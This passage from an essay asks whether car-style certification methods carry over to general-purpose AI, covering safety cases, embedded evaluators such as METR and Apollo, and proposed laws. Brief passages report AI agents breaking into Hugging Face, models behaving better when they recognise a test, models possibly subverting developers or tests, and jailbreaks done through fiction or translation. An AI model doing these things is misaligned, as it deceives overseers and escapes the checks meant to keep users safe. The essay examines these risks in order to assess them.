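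Anthropic has come closest to publishing a full safety case. In 2025 it issued a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic claimed there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage without being caught. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the report with access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

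A section of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 similarly concludes that there is a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Much of the published evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

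METR may well have been right about the risk, but unlike a vehicle authority, it couldn't refuse approval if it found a developer's evidence inadequate. It could only recommend better surveys and a revised report, and Opus 4.6 was already in use when it published its review in May. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account material from an earlier review, including five passages redacted from the public version of a report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

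OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and gives early guidelines for them, but no finished case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers a system's use "in a given context", which for a car is its ODD. Customers use each Anthropic or OpenAI model for thousands of purposes, so the published claims each cover one kind of catastrophe instead of one context.

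### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, traces the break-in to a stage of development long before any final test. It adds that many risks depend on how the company monitors a model as well as on the model itself.

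In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

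This right mattered in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers at least know that they can't check the conclusions for themselves. RDW gave the public less than this about Tesla. Redaction on this scale can be avoided. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

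OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
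|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Apollo | Find out whether models might secretly work against the developer's intentions |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work. Transluce's team gets only six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

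Apollo Research's task at OpenAI most resembles the review of a safety case. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that models attempted no subversion, because the monitors might have missed it.

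The publication terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The narrower pilot might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

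Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work before it has these standards to audit against.

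### Approval before release

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require models to be evaluated by independent organisations and approved before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards, even before internal use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

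The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version already included independent audits, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

None of the three is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

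China has something closer to advance approval. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a Chinese technical document, required a model to answer at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions acceptably and to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Much of the testing concerns forbidden political content, so a pass is little evidence of whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

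### Is any of this certification?

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | Who outside the company can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually the seller, sometimes a notified body | Requirements in the Act | The notified body, where the law requires one |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Under the Code, risk limits the developer sets | Nobody beforehand; the Commission can act afterwards |
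| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside auditor | A management standard | Nobody |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with METR as reviewer | Anthropic's own claims | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | METR, Apollo and others | Questions agreed with the company | Nobody |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent organisations | Federal evaluations | The federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |

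An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is certification, because an independent body finds that a process meets stated requirements. It corresponds to the audit of a carmaker's safety management system, but vehicle approval also includes a review of the particular product, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. METR examines the models and the evidence about them much more closely, but there is no agreed standard for what Anthropic would have to show to pass. Chinese registration has both an authority and pass marks, but it covers only a narrow set of dangers.

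None of the schemes proves how a model will behave. Anthropic calls the remaining risk "very low" but gives no number, whereas the European rules for automated vehicles at least suggest a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would introduce something like type approval for models, and officials would have to decide what evidence a model needs to pass.

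## Which methods carry over from cars to general-purpose AI?

Officials approving a general-purpose model would probably start with the methods they know from cars. Each method relies on a fact about driving, such as that cars stay on roads or that a crash leaves witnesses and a wreck. A method carries over if the same fact, or a workable substitute, holds for the model. Whether it does often depends more on the task someone gives the model than on the model itself.

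### One model in two jobs

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters, in which family doctors ask a specialist to see a patient. The model marks each letter "urgent", "soon" or "routine". If it produces anything else, an ordinary program ignores the output and passes the letter to a nurse. The hospital receives 100,000 letters a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. Nurses used to do the sorting, and they put 2 percent of the urgent letters in a slower queue. (All the figures about the hospital are invented.)

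Now suppose a company offers the same model to the public as an assistant, with tools that let it browse the web, send email and run programs. An assessor who tries to describe both jobs the way engineers describe driving gets this far:

| | Sorting referral letters | Open assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Typed letters from local family doctors about adult patients | Anything a person can type, and anything the tools can reach |
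| Unit of exposure | One urgent letter | A message, a task or an hour of work |
| Harm | An urgent letter in a slower queue | Bad advice, deleted files, fraud, help with a weapon and much else |
| Human baseline | The nurses' 2 percent | A different profession for each task, and nobody for some tasks |

The description of the letter sorter is complete enough to start testing. Two specialists agree on the right label for 2,000 urgent letters from the hospital's files, about five months' worth, and the model mislabels 20. Its miss rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.5 percent, so it beats the nurses. The test puts no patient at risk. It is also better than a simulated drive in one respect, because an old letter doesn't react to what the model does.

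### A bounded domain

An operational design domain works for a car because engineers can specify it and build the car to stay inside it. A hospital can limit a general-purpose model in much the same way by connecting it only to the referral inbox.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf wants AI developers to adopt the operational design domain, which defines the conditions a self-driving car is designed to operate in. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that without such a domain nobody can assess the risks of general-purpose models, because they have too many applications. She points to aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and has no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She proposes assessing risks separately for each intended use.

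The assessor looks for hazards in each combination of the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause harm, the groups that suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. One of her examples is a classifier that mistakes skin cancer on darker skin for something harmless because its training data didn't represent such patients properly. The letter sorter's average miss rate could hide a similar problem, and her list at least prompts somebody to look for it.

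Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match human values. A system can do what its developers intended and still hurt people, so an assessor has to study the harm it could cause as well as their intentions.

Her method doesn't cover how to estimate the likelihood of AI failures, which she considers an unsolved problem beyond the scope of her paper. A risk rating needs this likelihood as well as the hazard's severity. The hospital can estimate it by counting mislabelled letters, but the company with the open assistant mostly can't. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, describes part of the reason: the data from different training stages and the inputs in later use are often only partly observable, so nobody can simply compare the two.

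Even a narrow domain can be described incompletely. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a written domain reflects what people understand to vary. For a model that reads letters, a hospital would list the patients' ages and the medical specialties, but the model might also depend on a letter's layout, which no nurse would think to mention.

Separate assessments still suit products with a fixed purpose. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses operational design domains to assess high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman applies lessons from robotaxis to other physical machines, such as humanoid robots. Engineers can limit where a robot goes and how fast it moves, but those limits don't apply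 to a general-purpose assistant, which has no body.

The maker of a general-purpose AI assistant can forbid certain topics, but users can disguise a forbidden request as fiction or translate it into another language. Limits on tools are much harder to get around, because an assistant without access to email can't send any, whatever users type. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support. It counts Claude Code as general-purpose because Claude Code can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

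*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a certified domain for language-model agents that covers what they are allowed to do as well as what they are able to do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but be barred from it at certain hours. Such limits can partly replace the defined domain that general-purpose AI lacks, but they don't determine what a system does within them, since an assistant can use the same email account to send a reminder or a threat.

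### A catalogue of situations

Nobody can list every driving situation either, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires only that tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. This works if engineers can foresee the main kinds of danger, which is doubtful even for cars.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA, sorts self-driving cars' 2023 crashes in California into four groups in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026). Missed detections caused 10 percent of the crashes and planning mistakes caused 7 percent. She writes that developers had anticipated only these two groups. Another 33 percent involved unexpected actions by other people. In the remaining 50 percent, another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car, possibly because the self-driving car had braked for something that wasn't there. By her count, 83 percent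 of the crashes were of kinds that developers discovered only on the road.

The 50 percent figure is weaker evidence of phantom braking than it looks. If a robotaxi avoids most other crashes, rear-end crashes make up a larger share of its total even if they happen less often, as they probably do for Waymo. But Cummings's main conclusion doesn't depend on phantom braking, as the Cruise dragging case shows.

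A catalogue of situations is realistic for referral letters, because experienced nurses know what misleads a reader: a worrying symptom in the last line, two conditions in one letter, or the phrase "no sign of bleeding", in which a hasty reader sees only "bleeding". Users of the open assistant add new situations every day, so its developers can list harms instead, as the European Code of Practice does with its four dangers, and pay people to try to cause each one. Khlaaf warns that a general list of harms doesn't show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how likely it is.

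Testers must also ask a language model the same question many times, because its answer can change, as Cummings observes in Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026). Her evidence that language models are bad at mathematics is out of date, but their answers still vary. By the 3/n rule, 30 safe answers to one question show only that fewer than 10 percent of the answers would be unsafe.

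### Comparing the model with people

A human benchmark requires people who do the same job in similar conditions and leave records of their performance. In the hospital, those people are the nurses. For the assistant, the right comparison might be a doctor for a question about a rash and an accountant for a tax form, but many users would otherwise have asked nobody. Mediocre advice looks poor compared with a doctor's but may look excellent compared with none, so the result depends on the choice of comparison even more than it does for cars.

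For dangerous requests, developers can ask how much the model adds to what people could already do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's safety levels, one of which is for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. To test for this, a developer can have two groups of volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, one group using the model and the other using only a search engine. This comparison is a good substitute for a human benchmark, although it covers only one danger at a time.

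A model that beats the benchmark may still be unacceptable. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. The hospital would face the same objection from a patient whose letter the model marked wrongly but the nurses would have marked correctly.

### Counting exposure

Motorway miles differ from city miles, but a robotaxi company can count them separately. With the assistant, the choice of unit can change the harm rate a thousandfold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it handles a billion messages a day, a million of them begin a task with tools, and ten of those tasks cause serious harm. The harm rate is one in 100 million per message and one in 100,000 per task. The company could lower the per-message rate by encouraging small talk, without making the tasks any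 safer.

Deliberate misuse causes a worse problem, because the 3/n rule requires later cases to resemble the test cases, and with misuse they no longer do. Some users search for a model's weaknesses, whereas ice forms on a road regardless of how well the cars there handle it. Suppose one in 10 million phrasings of a forbidden question gets a dangerous answer. A test of a million random phrasings has a 90 percent chance of finding none, and the rule would then put the failure rate below 3 in a million. An attacker whose program tries 50 million phrasings has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then post it for everyone to use.

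Dalrymple and colleagues report that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it over several months. People can sabotage self-driving cars too, but usually one car at a time and in public.

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to defeat an AI system's safeguards. A safeguard that withstands experts for 1,000 hours is better than one that a beginner defeats in ten minutes. But testers can't tell from this measurement how often harm will occur, and the effort required falls to almost zero once somebody publishes a successful method.

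### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same blind spots. Suppose 100 hospitals of the same size use the letter sorter, and an update makes it overlook an abbreviation that appears in 2 percent of urgent letters. Each hospital then delays about two more patients a week, which its staff might put down to chance, but the total across all 100 hospitals is nearly 200 a week. A hundred teams of nurses would be unlikely to start overlooking the same abbreviation on the same day, because two nurses rarely have the same blind spot.

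Many self-driving cars can also fail at once for the same reason, but on a smaller scale. When a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025, they were all waiting to hear from remote operators, according to Cummings's interview in Physics Today. A robotaxi fleet has thousands of cars, but a popular general-purpose model can have hundreds of millions of users, and other companies build their own products on it. If a million people ask the same question and the model makes the same mistake each time, those answers are closer to one test than to a million independent tests.

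The hospitals can limit the damage by installing each update at a few sites first, while nurses there reread a random sample of letters. A company can also release an assistant's updates gradually. Gradual release works for harms that show up quickly and are small enough to tolerate while people learn from them.

Some harms are too severe and too rare to measure by counting them. Regulators could let robotaxi companies learn on the road because one crash injures a few people at most. But suppose society would tolerate an AI-assisted pandemic at most once in 1,000 years (a figure chosen for illustration). By the 3/T rule, confirming that limit would take 3,000 years without such a pandemic. Developers therefore have to test whether a model could help with the steps that lead to one.

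### Stopping safely

A car that can't make sense of a situation can usually stop. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings calls this an important safety feature but describes a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had stopped after losing contact with their remote operations centre.

The hospital's equivalent of a car's safe stop is to pass the letter to a nurse, which is safe only while there are enough nurses to take over the work. If the model has low confidence on 3 percent of letters, nurses receive about eight a day. If local doctors switch to a new letter template and the model has low confidence on all of them, nurses receive about 270 a day, and the hospital may no longer employ enough nurses to read them.

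A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is even simpler than stopping a car. But it has to recognise the danger first, and a user can split a dangerous project into a dozen questions that each look harmless. Refusing can also do harm, for instance when a nurse urgently needs to know the maximum dose of a drug.

When an AI assistant can use tools, stopping partway through a task can be dangerous. For example, an assistant moving a clinic's appointments to a new system might stop after deleting the old records but before copying the last thousand. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the assistant copy records before deleting them, keeping backups, and requiring a person's approval for any action that can't be undone. The assistant can then reverse its steps even when the task has no safe stopping point.

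### A model that recognises the test

All testing assumes that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. People wrote that software on purpose, but a general-purpose model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, since the wording of a task can contain clues that it is a test.

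Dalrymple and colleagues warned in 2024 that tests can hardly rule out the possibility that a system detects and subverts them. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behaved better when they were more aware of being tested. If good behaviour depends on that awareness, even a million more tests of the same kind would provide almost no further evidence that the model is safe.

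The hospital can avoid most of this problem by mixing old letters with known answers into the daily pile, where they look like all the others. Testing the assistant is much harder, because a convincing test of whether it would empty a customer's bank account requires something that looks exactly like a real account. Developers can also replay real requests, monitor the model in ordinary use, and look inside the network for signs that the model recognizes a test. None of these methods would establish how a model behaves in an emergency that has never happened.

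### Proofs about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI, and they propose proofs instead. Their "guaranteed safe AI" needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

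A proof of this kind would cover the consequences of a system's outputs, not just how its outputs relate to its inputs, as the network proofs described earlier do. It could therefore establish much more, but only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a chatbot is a hard case. Whether its advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the reader and the world.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, and also doubts that verification tools can usefully handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters.

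Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a proof may need only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without giving the exact temperature. To account for human behaviour, the 2024 paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them.

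The proposal is hard to apply to the open assistant because some reader could misunderstand or misuse almost any advice. A verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would reject nearly all of it. If the designers leave out the stranger reactions, they have to show that real people won't have them. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would build a cautious but valid model of human psychology, and the temperature example doesn't show how.

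Small errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. Ammann would shorten the period that each proof covers and add a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when the world stops matching the model. This could work well for a power grid, where a backup can restore a safe state, but a backup cannot undo some other actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

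Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then world models accurate enough for a safety guarantee must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, which is harder than predicting that one plan will work.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds that a uniform guarantee over a very large range of goals becomes meaningless, because a few hard goals weaken it for all the others. It recommends local guarantees instead. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, says that accurate predictions from a world model aren't enough to make a system safe, since errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

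Commenters on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disagree about how much proofs can guarantee. One supporter wants engineers to design software, cryptography and hardware that can be proved safe against attacks by AI. A critic agrees that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, but sees no way to prove that its harmless-looking requests won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The same problem applies to AI assistants that can browse the web.

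Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on guaranteed safe AI, has moved towards the supporter's goal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team and widened its work on proof tools because frontier models had improved faster than expected. A verified firewall is a likely first demonstration of that work.

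The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, considered timely international agreement less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, including through verified software and infrastructure. In the hospital example, this means proving that the sorting program never loses a letter, without trying to prove that the model understands each one.

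### Safety cases, audits and gradual release

A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence, so the format carries over easily. The hospital could claim that the model delays no more urgent patients than the nurses did, and support this with the test results, the nurse's role as a backup and the regular rereading of letters. For the open assistant, developers make a separate safety argument for each danger they list, so the safety case doesn't cover dangers that nobody listed.

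An audit of the developer carries over even more easily, because it doesn't depend on what users ask the model to do. The Dutch proposal for AI in vehicles relies on process audits instead of re-approving every model. The case for this approach is stronger for general-purpose AI, since nobody can write a full specification to check the model against. On this view, the most anyone can realistically do is audit the developer and release its models gradually.

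An auditor still needs a specific claim to check. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote that without legal standards, accountability practices are effective only to the extent that they assess claims already specified. An auditor can check a claim that the letter sorter misses fewer than 1.5 percent of urgent letters, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. Khlaaf, who wrote her paper at the same firm, adds that people often confuse risk management, which an organisation does continuously, with a risk assessment of a particular system. She also notes that the design of a trained model determines how it learns, not what it learns, so a well-run process can still produce a bad model.

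Gradual release fills part of this gap. Cummings argues that no system that learns from data can mature through simulation alone. In her 2023 article, she called for agencies to define reasonable operating boundaries for AI and issue permits based on them, much as California did for robotaxis. A company could start by releasing an AI assistant to 10,000 users who each give it 100 tasks. If none of these million tasks causes serious harm, the rate of serious harm is probably below 3 per million tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, a public release could still cause up to 300 serious harms a day.

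The first users may also include few attackers. Eriksson objects that Europe's car rules make the public subjects in an experiment. That objection applies here too, and the experiment is harder to stop because a company can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

### Learning from incidents

Crashes are hard to hide, even when a company leaves something out of its account, as Cruise did. Harm from an AI assistant leaves far fewer traces. A person who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. The victim of a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and the fraudster won't report it. The company may have a record of the conversation, but usually not of what the user did next.

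When a specialist finds cancer in a patient who waited in the routine queue, the hospital can trace the error by looking up the letter, the label and the version of the model. Sharing reports of these cases would also expose the faulty update, because 200 delayed patients a week with the same abbreviation in their letters are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Cummings credits shared accident reports with helping to solve the problems that automation brought to commercial aviation in the 1990s, and criticises self-driving car companies for not sharing what they learn.

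A reporting duty for a general-purpose AI assistant could begin with events the company can see, such as a user getting past a safeguard or the model taking an action nobody requested. Such reports would help developers find and fix flaws, as reports of near misses do for cars. They wouldn't give a reliable rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases go unnoticed.

### The methods compared

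| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | Narrow uses only | Ordinary software can hold a model to one task, but an open assistant accepts any request |
| Scenario catalogue | Narrow uses only | Staff know the difficult kinds of letter, but the public keeps inventing new requests |
| Human benchmark | Narrow uses only | It needs people who do the same job and records of their mistakes |
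| Exposure-based statistics for common, accidental harm | Narrow uses only | An open assistant has no natural unit to count, and much of the harm stays hidden |
| Exposure-based statistics for deliberate misuse and catastrophes | Fails | Attackers search for the rare failure, and society can't wait to count catastrophes |
| Fallback to a safe stop | Narrow uses only | A nurse can take over a letter, but stopping can't undo what an assistant has already done |
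| Safety case | Carries over | The format suits any clear claim, though it covers only the dangers that somebody lists |
| Audit of the developer | Carries over | It examines the company, whatever users do with the model, but can't show that the model is safe |
| Incident reporting | Carries over | Any company can report what it sees, though many harms from an open assistant will go unreported |
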